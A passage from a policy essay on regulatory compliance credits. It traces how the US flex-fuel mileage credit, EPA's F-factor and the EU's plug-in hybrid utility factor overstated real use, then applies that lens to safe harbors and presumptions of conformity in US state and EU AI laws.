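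Some critics quoted the department's projections but left out the main assumption behind them. *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming*, a statement by the advocacy group Environmental Defense, cited a NHTSA estimate that extending the credit would increase gasoline consumption by about 9 billion gallons. That matches the department's figure for 2005 to 2008 at 1 percent E85 use, which again assumes that carmakers would otherwise have made real improvements instead of paying fines.

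### Would carmakers have paid the fine?

We can't observe that alternative directly, but the Oak Ridge study that the U.S. Department of Transportation relied on concluded that CAFE was a binding constraint on American carmakers, meaning they would have built a less efficient fleet if the law had allowed it. That makes it more likely that they used the credit to avoid real improvements.

Mark Jacobsen, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion about the late 1990s in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (2012). He divided carmakers into those that met the standards easily, those that regularly paid fines, and those that worked to just meet the standards. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, which built nearly all the FFVs, were in the last group. Jacobsen argues that, besides the fine, breaking the rule could have brought them lawsuits, bad publicity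 and a loss of political influence. If so, they were unlikely to choose to pay the fine.

The same research suggests that the upper bound is too high, for two reasons. First, Jacobsen found that when the three companies sold fewer large vehicles to meet the standard, competitors that were not constrained by it sold more. Without the credit, those extra sales would have offset some of the fuel savings. Second, people drive slightly more when their cars use less fuel, and Jacobsen cites an estimate that this offsets 5 to 10 percent of the gasoline saved by CAFE.

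*Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) used the flex-fuel credit to estimate what real improvements in mileage cost carmakers. Carmakers have little reason to reveal this cost and may exaggerate it when arguing against a stricter standard, but the cost of E85 equipment was well known.

Suppose a company needs to raise its average by another tenth of an mpg. It can fit more vehicles with E85 equipment or make a real improvement by selling smaller vehicles or adding fuel-saving technology. If the E85 equipment is cheaper, the company will build more FFVs and drop the most expensive real improvement it had planned. It will keep making this trade until the next real improvement costs the same as the next batch of FFVs. At that point, anyone who knows the cost of the E85 equipment can infer the cost of the real improvement.

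In the example of the 100,000 trucks, the E85 equipment for 8,500 of them costs $8.50 to $17 per truck across the whole fleet. It raises the average by 0.7 mpg, so a full mile per gallon costs about $12 to $24 per truck. Anderson and Sallee did the same calculation with the industry's actual figures and estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle.

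The method works only if companies are building FFVs to meet the standard and are still below the cap on the credit, because a company that has reached the cap can't replace any more real improvements with FFVs. *The cost of CAFE standards* (2009), a blog post about a seminar Sallee gave on the research, reports that much of the paper went into checking such assumptions. The blogger tried hard to find a flaw and couldn't.

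The equipment's real cost to the company also depends on whether buyers pay extra for the ability to use E85. According to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, vehicles with and without the feature sold for the same price.

An anonymous reader of *The cost of CAFE standards* objected that FFVs saved no fuel, so their cost didn't show what it costs to save fuel. The blogger agreed that they saved none, but replied that the equipment matters to the argument only as a price the company was willing to pay. If a real improvement had been available for less, a profit-maximizing company would have chosen that instead.

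The blogger also worked out what the estimate would mean for drivers. A car that goes from 25 to 26 mpg saves about 154 gallons over 100,000 miles. At a generous $20 in lost profit per car, that is about 13 cents per gallon saved.

This makes the credit look worse in one respect, because the improvements it replaced were cheap. It also weakens the argument that companies would have paid the fine, because real improvements would have cost them less. An earlier version of Anderson and Sallee's paper, from 2009, points out that its estimate of $8 to $28 is well below the penalty of $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon.

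But the estimate applies to a small change in the standard, and real improvements become more expensive as a company makes more of them. DaimlerChrysler got 0.94 mpg from the credit for its 1999 trucks. To make up that much without the credit, it would have had to move from cheap improvements to costlier ones, and at some point it might have preferred to pay the fine. So the research suggests that companies would more likely have made real improvements than paid fines, at least for the first few tenths of a mile per gallon, but it doesn't prove that they would have closed the whole gap that way.

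Jacobsen notes that Anderson and Sallee found companies leaving some of the credit unused, which is puzzling if it was so cheap to earn. One explanation is that high gasoline prices in the 2000s led buyers to choose more efficient vehicles, so the standard hardly constrained companies. The credit would then have had little effect in those years, because companies had no need to avoid efficiency improvements that their customers already wanted.

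Jacobsen's other explanation is that something inside the companies kept them from taking a cheap opportunity. The managers who chose a truck's fuel system, for example, may not have been responsible for meeting the fleet standard. That would be a problem for Anderson and Sallee's method, which assumes that companies look for the cheapest way to comply.

The evidence suggests that the credit increased gasoline use in the late 1990s, probably by less than the department's upper bound, and that it had a smaller effect when gasoline was expensive. Its effect could therefore change from year to year even if the formula and the vehicles stayed the same.

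### How an unused feature did harm

Gasoline use rose because the credit counted toward the fleet average, not because the 8,500 trucks could also burn E85. If Congress had instead paid the company $200 for each FFV and kept the credit out of the average, the company would have had to reach 20.7 mpg in some other way, and its trucks would have burned about 58 million gallons a year instead of 60 million. If no owner ever bought E85, taxpayers would have wasted $1.7 million on fuel sensors and injectors, but gasoline use would not have risen.

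The credit did harm because the law let the company add a feature that saved almost no fuel in place of an improvement that would have saved 2 million gallons a year. A larger credit for the same feature would have done more harm, because the company could have skipped more improvements.

Sweden's experience suggests that rebates can have side effects too. Cristian Huse, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, studied the Swedish Green Car Rebate and found that changes in alternative-fuel vehicles relative to regular ones had undermined its objectives. Keeping a reward out of fleet-average calculations removes one way it can backfire, but companies and buyers will still respond to what it rewards.

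The harm from low use therefore depends on what a compliance credit lets a firm stop doing. If the firm can drop a measure that works, low use leaves the public worse off than it would have been without the credit. A credit that doesn't let the firm stop doing anything is only a waste of money when use is low.

### What the unused capability was worth

The best defense of the credit is that it was insurance against an oil shortage, and the strength of that defense depends partly on how much a shortage would have cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation considered the danger serious enough to put long-term energy security ahead of short-term effects on petroleum use. About 95 percent of the energy used in American transportation came from petroleum, and most vehicles could not run on anything else. The department cited studies estimating that another oil shock could cost the economy about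 $600 billion over three years.

Adding the equipment to 1.2 million vehicles, at $100 to $200 per vehicle, cost between $120 million and $240 million. Even the higher figure is only 0.04 percent of a $600 billion loss, so the insurance could have been worth buying if it reduced the damage only slightly, though the comparison also has to account for the chance that no shock ever came.

Offsetting made this insurance against an oil shortage much more expensive. If the department's upper bound is right, the credit added 772 million gallons to the country's petroleum use by 2000. At $1.52 a gallon, that is nearly $1.2 billion of fuel, about five times the higher estimate of the equipment's cost.

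The protection was limited at first. Even if flex-fuel vehicles had used all of the roughly 400 million gallons of ethanol available to them in 2000, they would have replaced only about 260 million gallons of gasoline, because ethanol contains about a third less energy per gallon. That is less than 0.2 percent of the fuel used on American highways.

The argument was stronger by 2016. The country's 19.6 million FFVs burned about 13.6 billion gallons of fuel a year, so in principle a far larger share of its fuel demand could have switched to E85. But there were still more than 6,000 FFVs for every E85 station, and most owners would have struggled to find E85 in a shortage.

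Vehicles also last a long time, which gives fuel companies years to build the missing E85 stations. EPA's figures suggest that about 93 percent of trucks are still in use in their fifth year and nearly half in their sixteenth. A flex-fuel truck that ran only on gasoline in 2002 could have switched to E85 a decade later without new equipment.

In California, E85 sales rose more than fivefold between 2016 and 2022 while the number of FFVs stayed roughly constant, so the 2016 sales alone understated how much E85 those vehicles could use. But the increase doesn't justify the credit's formula, which gave carmakers full value for E85 use on the day they built the vehicle. Five times the national E85 share for 2016 would still have been only about 6 percent.

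## How to tie a credit to use: the later rules for flex-fuel and plug-in hybrid cars

While Congress was shrinking the cap on the fuel economy credit, EPA tied credit to use in its greenhouse gas rules. Those rules limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new fleet, and EPA could decide how to score a vehicle that runs on two fuels. From model year 2016, it scored FFVs as if they never used E85, unless there was evidence that they did.

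### A credit that starts at zero

The F-factor is EPA's usage factor for E85. According to EPA's *E85 Flexible Fuel Vehicle Weighting Factor (F-Factor)* (2020), it is zero by default, so an FFV's score is its emissions on gasoline. Carmakers can get a higher factor in two ways. They can ask EPA to estimate FFVs' actual E85 use, and the result applies to every carmaker. Or a carmaker can submit data on its own vehicles, and EPA decides whether the data are adequate and what factor they support.

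The formula is a weighted average:

score = F × emissions on E85 + (1 − F) × emissions on gasoline

EPA gives the example of a vehicle that emits 350 grams of carbon dioxide per mile on gasoline and 330 on E85. With an F-factor of 0.14, its score is 0.14 × 330 + 0.86 × 350, or 347.2 grams per mile. The credit therefore lowers the score by 2.8 grams, less than 1 percent. Even an F-factor of 1 would only lower it to 330, because the formula counts all tailpipe carbon dioxide, including what burning ethanol releases.

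The 1988 act gave carmakers the 50 percent automatically, whatever the evidence showed. EPA's rule gives them no credit by default, so those that want it have a reason to help produce the evidence.

The company-specific route could also have rewarded carmakers for getting drivers to use more E85. A carmaker might have sold its FFVs mainly in areas with E85 pumps, or reminded owners that their cars could burn it, and then claimed a higher factor. But it would have gained from this only if its own figure exceeded the general one, which EPA set at 14 percent when actual use was below 2 percent. Even a carmaker whose customers used five times as much E85 as the average would have done better with the general figure.

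### Where the 14 percent came from

Carmakers asked for a factor in mid-2012. EPA proposed 0.20 in March 2013, took comments, and in November 2014 settled on 0.14 for model years 2016 to 2018.

The F-factor is a forecast of E85's share of all the fuel that a model year's FFVs will ever use. An FFV built in 2016 may still be on the road in the 2030s, so EPA has to estimate how much E85 and how much fuel in total FFVs will use in each future year. It weights each year by the miles that the model year's surviving vehicles will travel, then divides the weighted E85 by the weighted total. Early years count most because more of the vehicles are still running and each is driven farther. By EPA's figures, trucks travel 18,000 miles in their first year, but fewer than half survive to the sixteenth, when they travel about 10,600 miles each. The sixteenth year therefore has less than a third of the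 weight of the first.

EPA later found that it had done this calculation incorrectly in 2014, averaging the yearly percentages instead of adding up the fuel first. In the agency's illustration, vehicles use 19 units of E85 out of 20 units of fuel in one year and 10 out of 100 in the next. Averaging the two percentages gives 52.5 percent, but the vehicles used 29 units out of 120, or 24.2 percent. EPA described the mistake in its own analysis as minor.

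The choice of forecast mattered far more. EPA relied mainly on the *Annual Energy Outlook*, published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. In 2020, EPA applied the same method to the 2019 and 2020 editions. The average F-factor for model years 2020 to 2025 was 18.8 percent using the 2019 edition and 2.6 percent using the 2020 edition.

Most of the E85 projected in the 2019 forecast disappeared from the 2020 edition because the model's assumptions about biofuels changed. Federal law requires fuel companies to blend biofuels into the country's fuel supply, and the 2019 forecast assumed they would meet a 15-billion-gallon target entirely with ethanol. Ordinary gasoline can take only about 10 percent ethanol, so the model assumed FFVs would use the surplus as E85. The 2020 edition let biodiesel and renewable diesel help meet the target, as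 they were already doing in practice. EPA called the earlier projections "unrealistically high" and thought the newer ones were probably closer to reality.

The car and ethanol industries disagreed. The carmakers' trade association had used the 2019 forecast to calculate a factor of about 20 percent, partly by repeating EPA's averaging mistake. In April 2020 a group that included carmakers, ethanol producers and the Fuel Freedom Foundation, which promotes alternatives to oil, gave EPA a critique of the new forecast and also recommended 0.20. Their consultants had rerun the government's model with different assumptions:

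- The government would stop exempting small refineries from the biofuel requirement, so fuel companies would have to sell more biofuel.
- More stations already sold E85 than the official count showed.
- Drivers would accept a higher price for E85 than the forecast assumed.

Some of this was reasonable. The exemptions were a political choice that a later administration could reverse, and the official forecast had guessed how they would change. A factor that covers 25 years should also allow for some growth. But the group was asking for a factor more than ten times the highest annual share EPA had measured from 2015 to 2019, 1.9 percent. Even the factor already in force, 0.14, was at least seven times the measured share. Federal grants for new pumps had not noticeably sped up growth in the number of stations, and EPA saw little reason to expect a dramatic rise in E85 sales.

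EPA kept 0.14 anyway. In August 2019 it extended the figure to model year 2019 without a new analysis, citing the difficulty of forecasting and carmakers' need for certainty. In 2020 it had a draft analysis pointing to about 3 percent, but the industry disputed the underlying forecast and the pandemic had disrupted fuel markets. EPA extended 0.14 to model year 2020 and every later year until it adopts a new number, and asked for public comment.

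Before 2014, the factor would have stayed at zero while E85 use was in dispute. Once EPA published a factor of 0.14, that became the default, although no one had amended the rule. Carmakers then gained from uncertainty that would previously have counted against them. An expiry date that returned the factor to zero would have kept the burden of proof on carmakers, where EPA had first put it.

EPA also asked whether to base the factor on past fuel use, with or without a projection added. That would have been easier to defend. It would undercount E85 use if E85 stations spread quickly, but regulators could raise the factor later, which would give carmakers a reason to supply the data.

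### What the repair left in the mileage score

Congress's half-and-half credit ended with model year 2019. EPA still had to calculate a fuel economy figure for FFVs, and from model year 2020 the CAFE calculation uses the F-factor too. It also keeps the old practice of dividing E85 mileage by 0.15:

score = 1 ÷ (F ÷ credited E85 mpg + (1 − F) ÷ gasoline mpg)

EPA's example is a car that gets 36.6 mpg on gasoline and 26.9 on E85. Dividing 26.9 by 0.15 gives a credited E85 mileage of 179 mpg. (EPA's memo prints 244, the result of dividing the gasoline figure, but its final answer is correct.) With an F-factor of 0.14, the car scores 41.2 mpg.

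The table applies different E85 shares to EPA's two examples, which describe different vehicles.

| Assumed E85 share | Emissions example (grams per mile) | Mileage example (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, EPA's default | 350.0 | 36.6 |
| 1.5%, about the measured share | 349.7 | 37.0 |
| 14%, the adopted factor | 347.2 | 41.2 |
| 20%, the industry's request | 346.0 | 43.5 |
| 50%, Congress's old assumption | 340.0 | 60.8 |

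The new factor cut the car's bonus from 24.2 mpg to 4.6 mpg, but actual use would justify only about 0.4 mpg.

The same F-factor improves the emissions score by 0.8 percent and the mileage score by more than 12 percent. The difference comes from the divisor, without which the car would score 34.8 mpg, less than it gets on gasoline. The 41.2 mpg score is a fair measure of petroleum use for a driver who does 14 percent of their driving on E85, but the divisor magnifies the effect of any error in the F-factor. For each percentage point by which EPA overestimates E85 use, the percentage gain in the mileage score is about fifteen times the gain in the emissions score.

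Even so, the smaller bonus makes converting trucks less attractive to the carmaker. In the earlier example of 100,000 trucks, converting 8,500 closed the gap for at most $1.7 million. With an F-factor of 0.14, each flexible-fuel truck scores 22.5 mpg instead of 33.3, so the company has to convert about 30,200. That costs between $3 million and $6 million, and paying the $3.85 million fine might be no more expensive.

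Carmakers built fewer FFVs as the credit shrank. EPA reports that EIA lowered its forecast of FFV sales in 2020 to reflect manufacturers' recent behavior. The total fuel burned by FFVs also leveled off after years of rapid growth in the fleet, with 12.8 billion gallons burned in 2015 and 13.2 billion in 2019. EPA doesn't say why production fell, but the timing fits the carmakers' account of why they built the vehicles.

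### The American standards in late 2026

The F-factor now has very little effect. At the later penalty rate of $17, the shortfall in the 100,000-truck example would have cost the company $11.9 million. Congress set the penalty to zero in 2025, so the shortfall now costs nothing and a carmaker has no financial reason to convert any trucks.

NHTSA has also finalized much lower standards. It proposed them in December 2025, and its administrator signed the final rule on September 25, 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

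NHTSA says the reset removes "regulatory distortions" that led carmakers to design vehicles in ways buyers didn't want. The flex-fuel credit would be a fair example of such a distortion, though lowering the standard for every vehicle is a much broader remedy than correcting one formula. The Department of Transportation estimates that the rule will cut the average cost of a new vehicle by $1,300, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) reports that the government estimates total savings of $138 billion over five years.

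EPA designed the F-factor for its greenhouse gas standards, but it repealed all of those standards in February 2026, when it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The US therefore had little time to test a credit tied to use. EPA based the credit on an estimate of use, did not revise the estimate, and ended the program before anyone settled what the figure should be.

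### Plug-in hybrids and the fuel meter

European regulators have had a similar problem with plug-in hybrid cars, but they have had far better data on it. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the grid and a combustion engine for when the battery runs low. Like an FFV, it works perfectly well if the owner uses only conventional fuel, although it then still carries the extra weight of the battery.

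The official test starts with a full battery and repeats the same driving cycle until the charge stops falling. This gives two emissions figures, one for the period when the battery is draining and one for when the charge stays roughly level. The regulator then combines them:

official emissions = U × emissions while draining + (1 − U) × emissions at level charge

U is the *utility factor*, the usage factor for electric driving in plug-in hybrids. The formula is the same as EPA's for E85, except that U depends on the car. A car that can go farther on its battery gets a higher factor, because its owner can make more trips before the engine takes over.

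The stakes are much higher than they were for FFVs. *Good on Paper* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl, explains the fines. Carmakers in the European Union have to keep the average emissions of their new cars below a target. For 2025 to 2029, the EU-wide target is 93.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer, adjusted for each company. A carmaker that misses its target owes €95 for each gram over, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year. If it registers a million cars and misses by 5 grams, it owes €475 million.

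*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) acknowledged a "significant difference" between the official and real emissions of plug-in hybrids. It also requires new cars to carry a device that records how much fuel or electricity they use, so regulators no longer have to infer use from fuel sales.

*Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, 2026), a study by several German research institutes, is the most thorough analysis of these records. It covers 981,139 plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023. The cars averaged 5.9 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers, about four times the official figure and close to what conventional cars use. Only 27 to 31 percent of their driving was electric. Official estimates had assumed 84 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*.

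Failure to charge the car is only part of the explanation. Plötz and colleagues point out that the engine can run a good deal during the test's battery-draining phase, which ends only when the battery's net change over a whole cycle falls below 4 percent of the energy the cycle requires. On the road, the cars covered about 40 percent of their distance in this mode and burned 2.8 liters per 100 kilometers in it. Even an owner who charges constantly can't expect to use much less fuel than that in a typical model. So the old rule overestimated both how often drivers used the credited mode and how much fuel it saved.

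The gap has also widened. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published by Transport & Environment (T&E) in September 2026, reports on 220,000 cars registered in 2024. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from the EU's own meter data. In 2021, real emissions were 3.5 times the official ones, according to T&E. The 2023 cars emitted 138 grams per kilometer on the road and 28 in official tests. For 2024 cars, the figures were 145 and 24. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams, so the 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less.

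The formula explains most of why official emissions fell while real ones rose. The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids rose by about 10 kilometers between 2023 and 2024, to 78 kilometers. On the old curve, that raises the assumed share of driving on electricity from about 83 to 86 percent. The assumed share on the engine falls from 17 to 14 percent, which cuts a car's official emissions by roughly a sixth, close to the drop of about 15 percent that T&E found. Carmakers got lower official emissions for fitting bigger batteries, whether or not owners drove more on electricity.

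### Bending the curve

The EU's remedy was to make the utility factor rise more slowly with a car's range. The formula contains a scaling distance, originally 800 kilometers. The longer that distance, the more range a car needs to earn the same factor. The Commission planned two increases, the first based on the data available at the time and the second on data from on-board meters.

The table shows what each step means for a car with an electric range of 80 kilometers that emits nothing while its battery drains and 160 grams per kilometer afterwards. The last column gives the average gap that Plötz and colleagues calculated for the plug-in hybrids in their data.

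| Scaling distance | Assumed share in battery mode | Official emissions (g/km) | Real fuel use above official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 km, until 2024 | 86% | 22 | over 300% |
| 2,200 km, from 2025 | 59% | 66 | about 100% |
| 4,260 km, planned second step | 38% | 99 | about 40% |
| 7,200 km, fitted to real data | 25% | 120 | about 20% |

The last row is the researchers' estimate of what an accurate rule would need. They aimed for a gap of 20 percent between real and official fuel use because conventional cars have about the same gap, and they wanted to treat both kinds of car equally. The cars really covered 40 percent of their distance in battery mode, but the curve assumes a lower share, which makes up for the fuel they burn in that mode.

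The first increase began with newly approved models in January 2025 and reached all new cars a year later. The second was due to start with newly approved models at the end of 2026.

### The fight over the second step

Carmakers campaigned against the stricter formula. In *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (Källenius and Zink, 2026), the heads of the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations asked the Commission's president to keep the 2025 curve. They argued that the technology was improving quickly, that many new models could travel more than 100 kilometers on a charge, and that a stricter formula would undermine billions in investment while the industry was already losing jobs. The change would also push most plug-in hybrids above 50 grams per kilometer, the limit for counting as a low-emission vehicle, so they would lose various incentives.

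Källenius and Zink's best argument is that people drive on electricity most where public chargers are common and electricity is affordable. The electric share of driving ranges from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia. They conclude that governments should improve charging instead of penalizing the cars. They are right that a carmaker can't build Romania's charging network, just as Ford couldn't build E85 stations in Maine. But the lack of chargers doesn't make the existing score accurate. Even the Scandinavian figure is below the 59 percent that the 2025 curve assumes for a car with an 80-kilometer range.

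To increase electric driving, the German carmakers' association also proposed that cars show drivers how much of their driving is electric, or make them charge at least once every 500 kilometers. These proposals address actual use, but Plötz and colleagues estimate that the display would cut emissions by at most 7 grams per kilometer and compulsory charging by another 2 or 3, which would leave most of the gap in place.

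T&E (2025), by contrast, called for both increases to go ahead, followed by regular corrections from 2030 based on real-world data, with a separate adjustment for each carmaker. The separate adjustments resemble EPA's company-specific F-factor, but the meters would make it much harder for a company to benefit from a generous average.

The Commission wavered on whether to defer the tighter calculation. In December 2025, Energy Connects' *EU Mulls Five-Year Respite From Combustion Ban for Hybrids* reported that upcoming car rules would defer it. In June 2026, the Commission said it would go ahead with it on November 29. Then, on November 28, it proposed freezing the 2025 curve until January 1, 2030, for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes the Commission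 as saying that the freeze would give carmakers "temporary short-term flexibility" and encourage longer electric ranges. After 2030, the Commission would update the factors regularly from real-world data.

The 80-kilometer condition tests nominal capability, much like the old requirement that an FFV travel 200 miles on a tank of alternative fuel. The condition has some basis, since a longer range makes electric driving easier, but the meter data offer little support for treating these cars more leniently. When Plötz and colleagues looked only at long-range models, every method they used gave a longer scaling distance, which means a stricter curve.

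For the 80-kilometer car in the table, the freeze keeps the official figure at 66 grams instead of 99. If the maker's fleet is above its target, those 33 grams save it about €3,100 in fines for each car sold, compared with about $455 for a flexible-fuel truck in the earlier American example. The maker can use the 33 grams to sell more conventional cars and fewer battery-electric ones, as carmakers could once use flexible-fuel vehicles to offset inefficient trucks.

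Plötz and colleagues modeled this effect for Germany. Canceling only the second increase would add about 7 million metric tons of greenhouse gases by 2045, and canceling both would add 23 to 25 million. The Commission's proposal should add less than canceling the second increase alone, because it is temporary and leaves out cars with shorter ranges. These estimates depend on the assumption that carmakers choose the cheapest way to meet their targets.

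The German carmakers' association welcomed the freeze, while critics called it a "greenwash" (Hill, 2026, *"Greenwash:" European lawmakers want to delay more realistic emissions reporting for hybrids*). Neither side disputes that plug-in hybrids emit far more than their official figures. EPA could cite conflicting forecasts when it kept 0.14, but the Commission had records from about a million cars and proposed the delay to help the industry.

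The decision isn't final. The Commission has begun consulting national representatives on its technical committee for motor vehicles, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). The committee will vote on December 8, 2026, according to LeRaffl. The member states or the European Parliament could still object. If neither does, the freeze will apply retroactively from November 29.

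## How to find the credits in AI law

AI laws contain nothing like the flex-fuel formula, with its assumptions set out as numbers. Their compliance credits are usually clauses that relieve a company of a duty or a penalty, and four questions help to find them:

- What does the rule count?
- Who attests to it?
- What does the firm gain?
- Can that gain offset another duty?

The answers are easy for the flex-fuel credit. The rule gave credit for a fuel system, the carmaker attested to the system, and the credited mileage could make up for less efficient trucks.

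An AI rule might count a document, such as a safety framework; a capability, such as a filter built into the product; or a test, meaning the results of an evaluation. It might also count use, meaning that staff follow the framework or that the filter is running in the released product. Or it might count an outcome, such as how many people a system harms.

### The state laws on the largest models

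California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, while New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

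The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it is a fair guide to all three. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

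The developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and it has to tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

On paper, complying with these laws takes more than a document. The Illinois act penalizes a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 does too, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer complies with the incident-reporting rules by sending the report on time, however bad the incident was, so compliance doesn't measure outcomes.

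Developers attest to most of this themselves. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor gets unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied with the act's framework section and how good its internal controls are. The audit therefore takes use into account, but the auditor does not have to find out whether the framework made anyone safer.

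A developer that does all this gains only freedom from fines. Illinois caps those at $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and at $3 million for each later one. A developer can't make up for a late incident report with a thorough framework. The act also relieves nobody of duties under other laws.

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers, such as whether to hire someone. It replaces a broad AI act that the state passed in 2024 but repealed before it took effect. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

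Colorado's new law drops the old act's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists human review among the law's main requirements.

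The 2024 act had also presumed that a company used reasonable care if it completed the required steps, many of which were paperwork. This presumption was a compliance credit, and it disappeared along with the duty it relaxed.

### Presumptions and safe harbors

The provisions in AI law closest to the flex-fuel credit are presumptions of conformity and safe harbors. A *presumption of conformity* treats a firm that follows a named standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. A *safe harbor* protects a firm from liability if it follows a named practice.

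The European Union's AI Act uses presumptions for systems it calls high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing. Their *providers*, the companies that put them on the market, have to manage risks, document the design and meet requirements for accuracy and security. European standards organizations are writing harmonized standards, which specify in detail how to do this. According to the European Commission, a provider that builds its system to those standards will get a presumption of conformity.

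The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, who has to show that a system built to the standard falls short. Otherwise, the provider would have to show that its own approach meets the requirements. How much the public gains or loses from this shift depends on the standard. If a standard required only a procedure for checking accuracy, a provider could have its system presumed accurate just by having that procedure.

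Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonized standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or official specifications where they exist, that cover all the AI requirements. This is a real compliance credit, because applying the standards lets the manufacturer skip the outside assessment. But the manufacturer can't save the credit and use it for a different product.

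The same amendment treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This saves a company from proving the same thing twice, and the public loses no protection as long as the two sets of requirements match.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The standards that were supposed to make compliance easier are late, so the EU postponed the duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

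For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU relies on a code of practice. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, lets a provider use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Companies that sign the code have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, according to Stelling and colleagues.

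CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission concluded on August 1, 2025, that the code meets the act's requirements. But signing it does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment. A signatory has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find the argument weak. The Commission must also regularly evaluate whether participants are achieving the code's objectives. The US Congress stopped requiring this kind of study for the flex-fuel credit in 2007.

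Texas goes furthest in letting good practice excuse a violation. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from building or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar recognized framework. Otherwise, it can face a penalty of up to $200,000 per violation.

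So in Texas a framework can offset a breach of the law itself. The requirement to discover the violation limits this, because a company won't discover a violation through a framework it doesn't use. But NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, and a company and the state's attorney general could easily disagree about what substantial compliance involves.

Illinois also has a safe harbor, but it is much stricter. State officials have to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that match the act on catastrophic risk, incident reporting and independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow one of these instead. The declaration alone does not count as compliance, because the developer complies with the state act only to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and falling short of that rule violates the state act. Crowell & Moring consider federal AI legislation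 unlikely in the near term, so developers may have few federal rules to choose from.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one duty by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code. The developer would get this credit upon agreeing, before anyone knew whether it was complying.

### Relief that starts with a declaration

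The flex-fuel formula included an assumption about how drivers would use a vehicle. Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, the provider makes a similar assumption about how its own product will be used. A system for a sensitive purpose normally counts as high-risk. But according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, it does not if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment, documents it and registers the system. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

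Suppose a company sells software that checks job applications for missing pages. The company declares that the software performs a narrow procedural task, and so avoids the high-risk duties. Some employers then reject every applicant the software flags, without reading further. The software now affects who gets hired, although the company hasn't changed the code or the declaration.

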